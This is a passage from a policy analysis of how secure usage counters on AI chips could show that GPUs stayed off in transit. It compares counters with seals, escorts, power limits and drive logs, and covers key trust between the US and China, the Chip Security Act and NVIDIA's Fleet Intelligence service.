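Records in other parts of a server can expose an altered GPU counter because a cheat has to find and change each one separately. If the GPU's run time rises by five minutes during the journey but the drive in the same server gains 12 hours and three power cycles, the server, or at least the drive, evidently ran for half a day. That contradicts a claim that the whole machine stayed in its crate, though it doesn't prove that the GPU computed anything.

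Agreement between the parts is weaker evidence, as the Seagate case shows. Inspectors should record the drives' serial numbers and hours at site A. Otherwise, at site B they would have no earlier hours to subtract from the new reading and might not notice that a drive had been replaced.

Physical wear can help check a solid-state drive's log. Buddhanoy and Ray (2024), in *Fortifying the NAND Flash Supply Chain with Innovative Security Primitives*, use damage in flash cells to estimate how many erase-and-rewrite cycles a block has gone through. Their method gave accurate results on current 3D flash chips from a leading manufacturer. It could expose a log that someone had reset after years of heavy use. A short session would be much harder to detect, because adding one cycle to every block of a four-terabyte drive that spreads its wear evenly takes about four terabytes of writes.

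The table shows which claims each trace could contradict if the inspector has a reading from site A and nobody has altered the trace itself.

| Trace | Claim it could contradict | Use it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between ring oscillators | That an apparently new chip has hardly run | Hours or days on a chip with years of use |
| New memory errors | That the chip, or a whole shipment, stayed off | Any session without an error |
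| Memory repair dated during the journey | That the chip stayed off on that date | Nearly all use, because repairs are rare |
| Power-smoothing wear | That the GPU did no long stretch of work | Short sessions, and any work with the feature off |
| Drive hours and power cycles | That the server stayed off | GPUs running in another server |
| Wear in a drive's flash cells | That a drive with a low hour count is nearly new | Sessions that write little data |
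| Management-controller log | That nobody started the server | GPUs running in another server |

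## What does a counter add to seals, escorts and cut power?

Seals, escorts and disconnected power show whether anyone had the chance to run a chip, and a counter adds evidence of whether it ran. That evidence adds little on a short journey with an inspector in the vehicle. It is more useful when chips spend months in storage or travel in many small lots, or after an incident when nobody can say what happened to them. Whoever holds a chip can tamper with both its counter and the traces that use leaves on it. Seals and escorts mostly fail for other reasons, so they complement a counter better than those traces do.

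### Six ways to show that a chip stayed off

| Measure | What it observes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector travelling with the chips | People, cables and movements within sight | The inspector sleeps, loses the vehicle or takes a bribe |
| Sealed container | Whether somebody opened it | Somebody copies the seal, cuts through a wall, or runs the chips with the doors shut |
| Camera | Movement in its field of view | The light or power fails, or something covers the lens |
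| Disconnected or metered power | Electricity in the known cables | Somebody brings a generator or uses a hidden cable |
| Removal of essential parts | Nothing; it only makes the chips harder to run | Somebody has spare parts |
| Secure meter on the chip | Whether the chip ran between two readings | Somebody alters the count, the reading or the chip's identity |

The first five all work on chips already sold, including H100s, which have no secure meter.

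An escort sees the most and can raise the alarm during a diversion. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), rules out having people watch nuclear material round the clock because of the cost, and relies mainly on cameras and seals. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) counts a person-day of inspection as one inspector for up to eight hours, so keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes three person-days every day, or 15 for a five-day journey.

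A seal shows that somebody opened a container but doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA's simplest seal is a metal cap with random scratches on the inside, which staff photograph before use and compare with the photograph afterwards. In 2011 the agency was checking about 20,000 of these a year. Its electronic seal sends a pulse of light round a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. If somebody opens its housing, the seal erases its secret keys and becomes unusable.

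Inspectors also have to examine the container, since a thief could cut out a panel and weld it back without touching the seal. AI chips in a data centre built into a shipping container can run while the seal on the doors stays intact, if somebody connects power and cooling from outside. Inspectors would therefore have to seal the power inlet as well.

An article in *Disarmament Diplomacy*, from the Acronym Institute, objects that the United States developed the IAEA's metal seal and one of its electronic seals for domestic use, and that they were changed very little for international use. A domestic seal mainly has to reveal tampering by a thief or a dishonest employee, whereas a treaty seal may have to withstand tampering by the government that owns the building. The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every seal it authorises, and AI inspectors should insist on the same.

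Cameras can provide good evidence that nobody touched a stack of crates. One portable IAEA model could run for 100 days on batteries and store 150,000 images, or about one a minute, which is frequent enough to catch someone unpacking a server. But if a server is already plugged in, it is hard to tell from a picture whether its chips are computing.

Cutting the power is the most direct measure, and a warehouse doesn't have to lose all of it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that an H100 needs about a kilowatt, so a store with a 16-kilowatt supply can run only about 16 of them, the number that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. If the store holds 10,000, a forbidden training run would take 625 times as long as with full power. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a run take over a hundred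 times longer, so a limited supply would meet their standard unless somebody brought in more power. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

Removing a GPU server's power supplies or main processors is a cheap way to keep it from starting. The parts could travel in a different vehicle or stay with the inspectors. But these are ordinary goods, and a state could keep a stock of them. Removing a part made for that type of server, such as the board that carries the eight GPUs, would be better. Even then, somebody could fit a spare during the journey, run the server and take the spare out before delivery. Removing the original part would not produce any record of that use.

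### Why counting the chips on arrival is not enough

Like a counter, an electronic seal travels with the cargo and stores a record that inspectors can check on arrival. But a counter records use instead of access, and it stays with the chip after somebody opens the container.

According to the IAEA's glossary, a problem with a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that somebody removed nuclear material, and nuclear inspectors ultimately settle the question by verifying the material itself. For example, if a container should hold eight kilograms of plutonium, they can measure whether it still does.

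That method doesn't work for chips, because somebody can run a GPU for a week and put it back in its crate, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing. Inspectors who counted the chips and checked their identities would find nothing wrong. Reading a trustworthy usage counter is the closest equivalent to measuring the plutonium again, because it can show whether a chip was used even when the other evidence has failed.

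An unchanged count shows that the chip wasn't used, but not where it was or whether somebody altered it. Even if the chip never ran on the way, somebody could use an unobserved week to fit a circuit that lets it run uncounted later, and it would still pass its inspection at site B. An intact seal on a sound container is much better evidence that nobody altered the chip.

A counter also reveals misuse only when inspectors read it on arrival. Ten thousand H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in 28 hours, so if the run began at the start of a five-day journey, inspectors would learn of it more than three days after it ended. A stolen chip never arrives, so inspectors get no reading from it.

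### Two measures with different weaknesses

The IAEA often covers a likely route for diverting nuclear material with two devices that are functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". Its examples are two different types of seal, a seal plus a camera, and two kinds of surveillance equipment based on different techniques. According to its glossary, inspectors normally use two devices where the material is difficult to verify. The second device increases their confidence in the result and reduces how often they must remeasure the material.

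The benefit depends on how the two measures fail. For any measures A and B,

*P*(both miss) = *P*(A misses) × *P*(B misses, given that A missed)

If two measures, A and B, each miss 10% of violations and fail independently, B misses 10% of the violations that A missed, so both miss only 1%. If whatever defeats A always defeats B too, both miss 10%, and adding B catches no more violations.

Even a rare shared cause of failure can greatly increase the share of violations that two measures both miss. Suppose that in 2% of violations a bribed inspector defeats both measures, and that they otherwise fail independently. Each measure still misses 10% of violations overall, but together they miss about 2.7%, nearly three times the 1% they would miss if they were fully independent. Adding a third measure that the same inspector could defeat would only lower this to about 2.1%. Sending a different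 inspector to each site would be more useful.

A second measure also produces its own false alarms. If each measure raises a false alarm in 1% of honest shipments, about 2% of honest shipments will have at least one. Inspectors should therefore decide beforehand what to do if, for example, the seal is broken but the count is unchanged.

A counter and a metal seal come close to the IAEA's ideal, because forging the scratches inside a metal cap takes quite different skills from altering a number inside a chip. An electronic seal has more in common with a counter, because both sign their records with secret keys. If the same manufacturer supplied the circuit that stores the keys in each, one flaw could expose the keys in both.

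Still, no seal is fully independent of a counter inside the container, because someone who opens the container undetected gets the time alone with the chips needed to attack the counter. If half of the violators who beat the seal could then alter the count, the seal and counter together would miss 5% of violations instead of 1%. Fewer of those violators could alter a count held in fuses on the compute die than one held in rewritable memory on the board.

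Technicians who bring a generator can run a chip whose power has been disconnected, but a working counter will record the session. If the counter relies on the chip's ordinary driver, however, they could also bring their own software, and the session would go unrecorded.

### Counters in layered verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A layer has to cover every part of the verification problem by itself, from the accuracy of declared training runs to the existence of hidden data centres. A usage counter covers only a small part, so it would be one mechanism within the on-chip layer.

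One proposal for keeping chips out of undeclared clusters is to follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and possibly cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. This establishes where chips are and who owns them. A counter would add evidence of what a chip did between two checks, which this tracking doesn't establish.

One proposal for dealing with hidden clusters is a chip that refuses to run forbidden work. Such a chip would need no escort, but its proposers warn that someone could use the built-in enforcement against the chip's owner. A counter can't switch anything off, so a state might accept it more readily.

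They are pessimistic about on-chip security in general. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken security features from leading companies, and the inspecting side may not trust the firm that designed or made the chip. They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, especially if the mechanisms are complex. A counter is simple, which helps, but a signed reading still depends on the chip's secret key.

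Baker and colleagues suggest counters for some narrower purposes. One would go up with every clock cycle that a chip runs without approved firmware. Another, perhaps made of fuses, would count the certificates that a chip has issued for its work, so that the owner couldn't delete one without being noticed. They also remark that if inspectors could trust the performance counters on the chips, they wouldn't need external sensors to infer how much computing took place. Equally, inspectors don't need the counter if they can fully trust the external evidence.

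Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. They argue that inspections can often replace technology that isn't ready, and that weak measures are worth having if several are combined. One of their building blocks, "tamper-evident chips", combines video surveillance with seals or packaging on the chips and possibly remote attestation. A signed usage count would be easy to add. They point out that tamper evidence helps catch violators but doesn't stop them, so it needs enforcement too.

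Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals shows a similar order of preference. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include on-chip verification. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, which they consider reliable because every chip is inside, but this wouldn't cover chips in transit.

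### Escorted journeys, long storage and broken custody

The case against counters is strongest for a short transfer. Suppose a sealed lorry takes 500 H100s to another site in six hours, with an inspector on board and the servers' power supplies in a second vehicle. To use the chips, somebody would have to stop the lorry, open it, find half a megawatt of power and repack everything without the inspector noticing. If the escort and seal together miss 1% of violations, adding an independent counter that misses 10% would reduce the share missed to 0.1%. Manufacturers would have to design the counter into every chip for this small gain.

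The same counter helps much more in an unattended store where a seal is the only other measure. If the seal misses 10% of violations, adding the counter cuts that to 1%. Keeping one inspector at the store at all times would take 1,095 person-days a year, or about 3.7 working years at the IAEA's figure of 300 person-days per working year. Seals and a limited power supply are far cheaper, but the main batteries in the IAEA's electronic seal last only two years, and an adversary can spend that time studying the building. A count stored in fuses needs no battery while the chip is off.

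Escorts also require more labor when shipments are small. Suppose two million chips, about a tenth of the world's frontier AI chips, were moved in five-day shipments, each with one inspector on duty at a time. In lots of 10,000, the escorts would take 3,000 person-days, or ten working years. In lots of 500, they would take 60,000 person-days, or 200 working years, and meeting the draft treaty's 120-day deadline would require about 600 inspectors.

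Seals and counters together could cover every journey without an escort. Each lot would travel under a seal, and the treaty's inspectors would read its counters at the destination, where they would be working anyway. The IAEA already lets an operator's staff attach the agency's electronic seal, provided that inspectors verify the seal before anyone removes it.

Even a well-planned escort can fail if a lorry crashes, a customs officer opens the container, or firefighters break a seal to get into a burning warehouse. If 10,000 H100s are out of sight for six hours, they add 60,000 unverified chip-hours, enough for 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An innocent owner could not prove from seals and escorts alone that the chips were not used. If the readings on secure counters were unchanged, those hours would no longer count as unverified.

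This works only if someone read the counters before the chips left. Inspectors could therefore read them before every journey, including escorted ones, and afterwards reread only a few randomly chosen chips unless something goes wrong.

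## Who would build such counters, who would trust them, and how soon?

Inspectors could start using existing run-time records within weeks, but those records are too weak to rely on against a state. Fitting meters to chips already sold would probably take more than a year, and secure meters inside new chips might not be widespread until the 2030s. Even then, a count signed with an American company's key would convince China only if China trusted the company. American lawmakers are considering requiring checks on where exported chips are, but a chip's location doesn't show whether anyone has used it.

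### What each route requires

| Route | What has to change | Who can do it | Which chips it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Documentation and inspection procedures | Inspectors, preferably with the maker's help | Chips that keep no lasting record |
| New firmware for sold chips | The chip signs its run time together with its identity | In practice only the maker | Chips that cannot sign a report |
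| Added board-level meter | A recorder and tamper-evident fixings on each board | Any competent electronics company | Chips that inspectors have not found |
| Secure meter in new designs | The processor itself | Chip designers and the factories that make their chips | Every chip made earlier |

To use existing records, inspectors mostly need each maker to explain how its records work and what protects them. If NVIDIA refused, a laboratory could work out much of this about the black box by studying a few boards.

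These records may be all that inspectors have when they need them most. The draft treaty's 120-day deadline for gathering the larger clusters would probably cause the agreement's biggest movement of AI chips. Nobody could fit millions of meters before that move, and a meter installed on arrival would record only what the chip did afterwards.

### Changing chips that are already in use

New firmware is the quickest real improvement. An H100 can already sign a report about its identity and software, so NVIDIA could try to add the run time to that report. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the American think tank CNAS, also proposes firmware updates as a first step, but for a different purpose, which is to give exported chips an early form of operating licence, without which they would not run.

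A firmware update would leave the total in rewritable flash memory, so someone could still lower it. An owner might also load the old firmware for the journey, use the chip, and reinstall the new version before the inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse older versions permanently, which usually means burning a fuse that records the lowest version allowed.

Some H100s might have spare fuses that could hold a coarse usage count too. NVIDIA already burns fuses after sale to disable faulty memory on certain GPUs of that generation, so at least some fuses remain writable. NVIDIA's engineers would have to determine whether enough are free and whether firmware can access them safely.

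NVIDIA could release signed run-time readings as an ordinary update before any agreement existed, so that they would be available for the agreement's first 120 days. This would take little effort, but it would not help with older GPUs that cannot sign reports or with other makers' chips.

A board-level meter needs less cooperation from the chip's designer. At $3.70 each, elapsed-time recorders for the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $75 million. Labour would be a bigger obstacle. If the chips sat eight to a server and each server took a technician one hour, installation would take about 2.5 million hours. A thousand technicians each working 2,000 hours a year would need about 15 months, not counting travel, failed installations or the time to design and test the meter.

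Inspectors would also have to watch the installation, or an owner could connect the meter to the wrong signal. Like any counter on the board, the meter would not record work the processor did on another board. Retrofitted meters therefore make most sense for chips that are already under seal in a known facility and may have to move again.

### How long secure meters would take

CNAS estimates that leading firms could develop a hardened security module in 18 months to four years. The module would check a chip's firmware and, where required, its operating licence. CNAS says current AI chips have some of the parts, and that the main difficulty is making the hardware reveal or resist tampering.

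A usage counter is simpler than that module, so its circuit might take less time to design. But somebody still has to protect the key that signs the count, and that is the hardest part of the CNAS design. The estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to how long it would take to develop a counter that inspectors could trust, but it is probably too long for one meant only to catch careless owners.

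Ansari also cites the same researchers' estimate that it would take another four years before enough chips in use have the mechanism. If firms began in January 2027 and both estimates were right, they would finish development between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. Widespread deployment would follow between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

CNAS published its estimate nearly three years ago, but the estimated time only starts when firms commit engineers to the work. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as lacking a working prototype, and Petrie and colleagues did not intend their proof of concept to be fully secure.

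The four years for deployment reflect how slowly new chips replace old ones. NVIDIA's current rate of 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month would add about 3.5 million in four years. If they all had secure meters and nobody retired an old chip, metered chips would make up only 15% of the total. But each Rubin GPU does the work of almost nine H100s, so if the older chips matched an H100 on average, the metered chips would have about 60% of the computing power.

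The other 20 million chips would still be a serious problem for a treaty with a ban that a thousand H100s can breach in under twelve days. Inspectors would have to keep using seals and power limits on those chips until the chips wore out or were destroyed. A treaty that reduced demand for new chips would also slow the replacement of old ones.

As an interim step, CNAS suggests that engineers could first make chips tamper-evident, which may be enough where inspectors visit occasionally, and leave full tamper resistance for later generations. This particularly suits a counter on a travelling chip, because an inspector has to be present to read it anyway.

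Chip firms also need a reason to start building such counters. CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", in which the US government promises firms better access to foreign markets if they build in specified security features. For example, the government could agree not to extend export controls to more countries. This costs no public money directly, but it works only as long as firms believe a later administration will keep the promise. CNAS also proposes having outside laboratories develop tamper-resistant enclosures and offering a public prize for finding security flaws in today's chips.

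Ansari warns that the opportunity to require meters is shrinking. A handful of countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so their governments could require meters in nearly all such chips, but this becomes harder as manufacturing spreads. Ansari expects developing and deploying the meters to take about as long as this concentration lasts. A treaty that included China could require meters in Huawei's chips as well, which would make the concentration less important, but American inspectors would then have to rely on a counter designed in China.

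### Whose key signs the count?

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement they propose, and they assume little trust between the two. Each country must be able to verify compliance to its own satisfaction. A signed reading from an NVIDIA chip meets that requirement poorly, because NVIDIA designs the counter, installs the key and issues the certificate used to authenticate the key.

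How much an inspector can trust the maker's part in a counter reading depends on who owns the chip. When an H100 moves between two data centres in China, an American inspector has fairly good reason to trust NVIDIA's part. The Chinese owner is more likely to worry that the chip does something besides count. When an H100 moves between two data centres in Texas, its maker and owner answer to the same government, so a Chinese inspector has to consider that they might cooperate. An American inspector faces the same problem when a Huawei chip moves within China.

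The simplest way for a chip maker to help an owner cheat is to issue a genuine certificate for a key that isn't inside any chip. Software with this key could then sign whatever count the owner wanted. Inspectors can block this by recording each chip's public key at the first reading and accepting only that key afterwards.

The maker would then need a copy of the chip's original private key. NVIDIA says it destroys all copies outside the chip, but a Chinese inspector can't verify that none remain. It would be better for the chip to generate its own key in front of both sides after leaving the factory. Even this depends on the chip's random-number generator, since a rigged one could produce keys that look random but that its designer can predict.

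A maker could also leave the keys alone and rig the counter. Suppose the counter pauses whenever the chip receives a particular 128-bit sequence. An inspector who tried a billion sequences a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Testing the finished chip from outside can catch mistakes but has practically no chance of finding a well-hidden command.

### Open designs, dismantled chips and rival meters

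Publishing the counter's design would let Chinese and American engineers look for such commands before anyone made the chip. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the processor that guards the keys. Both projects publish designs for a "root of trust", the small circuit on which the rest of a device's security depends.

Inspectors have to know that the chip cannot run without advancing the counter, so they need to see how the counter connects to the rest of the processor. NVIDIA is unlikely to publish the layout of a whole GPU, and a state would be reluctant to let a rival study its best chip. A small team of cleared engineers from each side could examine the relevant parts under supervision. This would reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets, but fewer experts would be looking for flaws.

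A factory might not follow the published design. Inspectors could check by choosing finished chips at random, removing their layers one by one and comparing microscope images with the approved layout. If the maker had put the same visible trapdoor into every chip, inspecting one chip would be enough to find it.

If the maker had altered only some chips, inspectors would need to sample as many as they would for readings, but checking a chip would destroy it. They would need 300 H100s, costing about $9.3 million, if 1% were altered, and 1,170, costing about $36 million, if only 24 in a batch of 10,000 were altered. Some alterations would also be very hard to see, because changing the chemical doping of a few transistors can change what a circuit does without changing its visible shape. Inspectors could not tell from a microscope whether somebody had kept a copy of the chip's key.

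If the count is stored in fuses, an inspector could also check it by dismantling a few chips after a journey, counting the burned fuses under a microscope and comparing the total with the signed reading. This check doesn't depend on anyone's signing key. For a shipment of 10,000 H100s, the twelve randomly chosen chips needed to detect a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $370,000, or roughly 0.1% of the shipment's value. The check would work less well with antifuses, whose state is much harder to see. It would also miss a session in which a rigged counter never burned a fuse.

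The remedy that requires the least trust in a rival is for each side to make its own meter. Every board would carry one American and one Chinese meter, and each side would rely on its own. To hide a chip's use, an owner would then have to defeat a meter made by the rival, which wants to detect that use. This arrangement fits Scher and colleagues' emphasis on independent verification by the two countries.

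The owner could reasonably fear that the rival's meter contained a listening device or an off switch. Taking apart a random sample of the meters can reduce that fear. Suppose the United States supplies 1,100 meters, and China picks 100 at random to take apart and installs the rest. If 5% had a hidden device that inspection would reveal, China would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one meter had such a device, the chance would be 9%. China would also learn exactly how the American meters worked, which would help it plan an attack on the ones it had installed.

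Normally only one company designs the compute die, so a meter made by the other side has to sit in the package or on the board. The most independent meter therefore has the weakest physical connection to the chip, so two rival states would probably get more from a fuse counter on the die plus rival-made seals than from two electronic counters on a board.

### Back doors and kill switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA rejected suggestions that exported chips should contain a way to disable them remotely. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." because hackers could exploit them. It added that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor".

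According to Fortune (2025), Chinese regulators had raised the same concern a few days earlier, when they summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company sells in China. Citing unnamed American experts, they said NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. They also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

CNAS had already replied to the general objection, arguing that on-chip mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors because the chip's user can make claims that others verify without seeing sensitive data. This is a good answer for a usage counter, because its design can be public, it doesn't need a network connection, and its total contains no information about where the chip has been. The answer is weaker for the operating licences that CNAS also proposes, since a chip that stops when its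 licence expires has a kind of off switch.

Some counters could also let an attacker disable a chip. In the strictest designs, the arithmetic units wait until the chip has burned a fuse, and the chip stops working when its fuses run out. An attacker who could restart such a chip thousands of times might use up its fuses and disable it permanently. It would be safer to let a chip with a full or faulty counter keep computing, while visibly showing that it is no longer metered.

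No counter design can prove to China that an NVIDIA chip contains nothing hidden. That problem already exists for every NVIDIA chip in China, so a simple, well-documented counter would add little to it. China might also find counters easier to accept under a treaty that put the same ones in American data centres than under an American export rule that applied only abroad.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

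The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025. Before introducing it, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. That August, a senior official said the government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to locate, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

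The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's central requirement: within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, as far as is practicable with available techniques.

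The definition of a mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came.

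None of these provisions requires a usage record. A counter alone would not satisfy the quoted requirement, because it can't show which country a chip is in. The requirement also leaves out chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones a Chinese inspector would most want to check. The audits could still help prepare for a treaty, because an auditor inspecting a server could also record its GPUs' identities and run times as a baseline for later readings.

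The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this".

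Foster says NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His recollection is therefore modest evidence that the tracking is feasible, but no evidence about secure usage meters, because a chip can respond to a location signal without keeping a lasting count.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In the summer of 2026, lawmakers moved to add three chip measures that Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

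On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Negotiators were expected to release the final text later that month. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

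### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its own opt-in monitoring service in December 2025 and repeated that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses a program installed on the host computer to send measurements to NVIDIA's cloud. The program, whose source code is public, can read a GPU's state but not change it.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service has been optional, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), the tool can verify the identity and location of equipment for Commerce Department audits and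 already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the estimated world total of frontier AI chips.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature, utilisation and errors, and its reports can show past downtime. NVIDIA's description of it does not mention a lifetime usage total. If a GPU moves from site A to site B, the service will show that it stopped reporting at A and later resumed at B. The gap would look the same whether the chip was in a crate or running without the reporting program.

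The service also checks each GPU's integrity daily or on demand, using measurements that the GPU signs. This works on Blackwell and Rubin but not on the H100's generation, even though the H100 can sign reports in other settings. The signature covers the chip's configuration but not the utilisation figures, which the program collects on a computer that the owner controls.

NVIDIA could add the black box's run time to the figures the program sends. Its servers would then hold a dated history for each board, and a total lower than an earlier one would reveal a rollback. The history would not reveal that an owner had run a chip for two hours in transit and then restored its last reported total. But inspectors would have a starting figure for every enrolled board, even if nobody had taken a reading before the journey.

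The error data might be just as useful. NVIDIA says the service continuously gathers anonymous information about faults across its customers' GPUs. The company could use this to work out how often healthy chips log memory errors per hour of running. Inspectors would need to know that rate before treating a few dozen new errors in a shipment as a sign of secret use.
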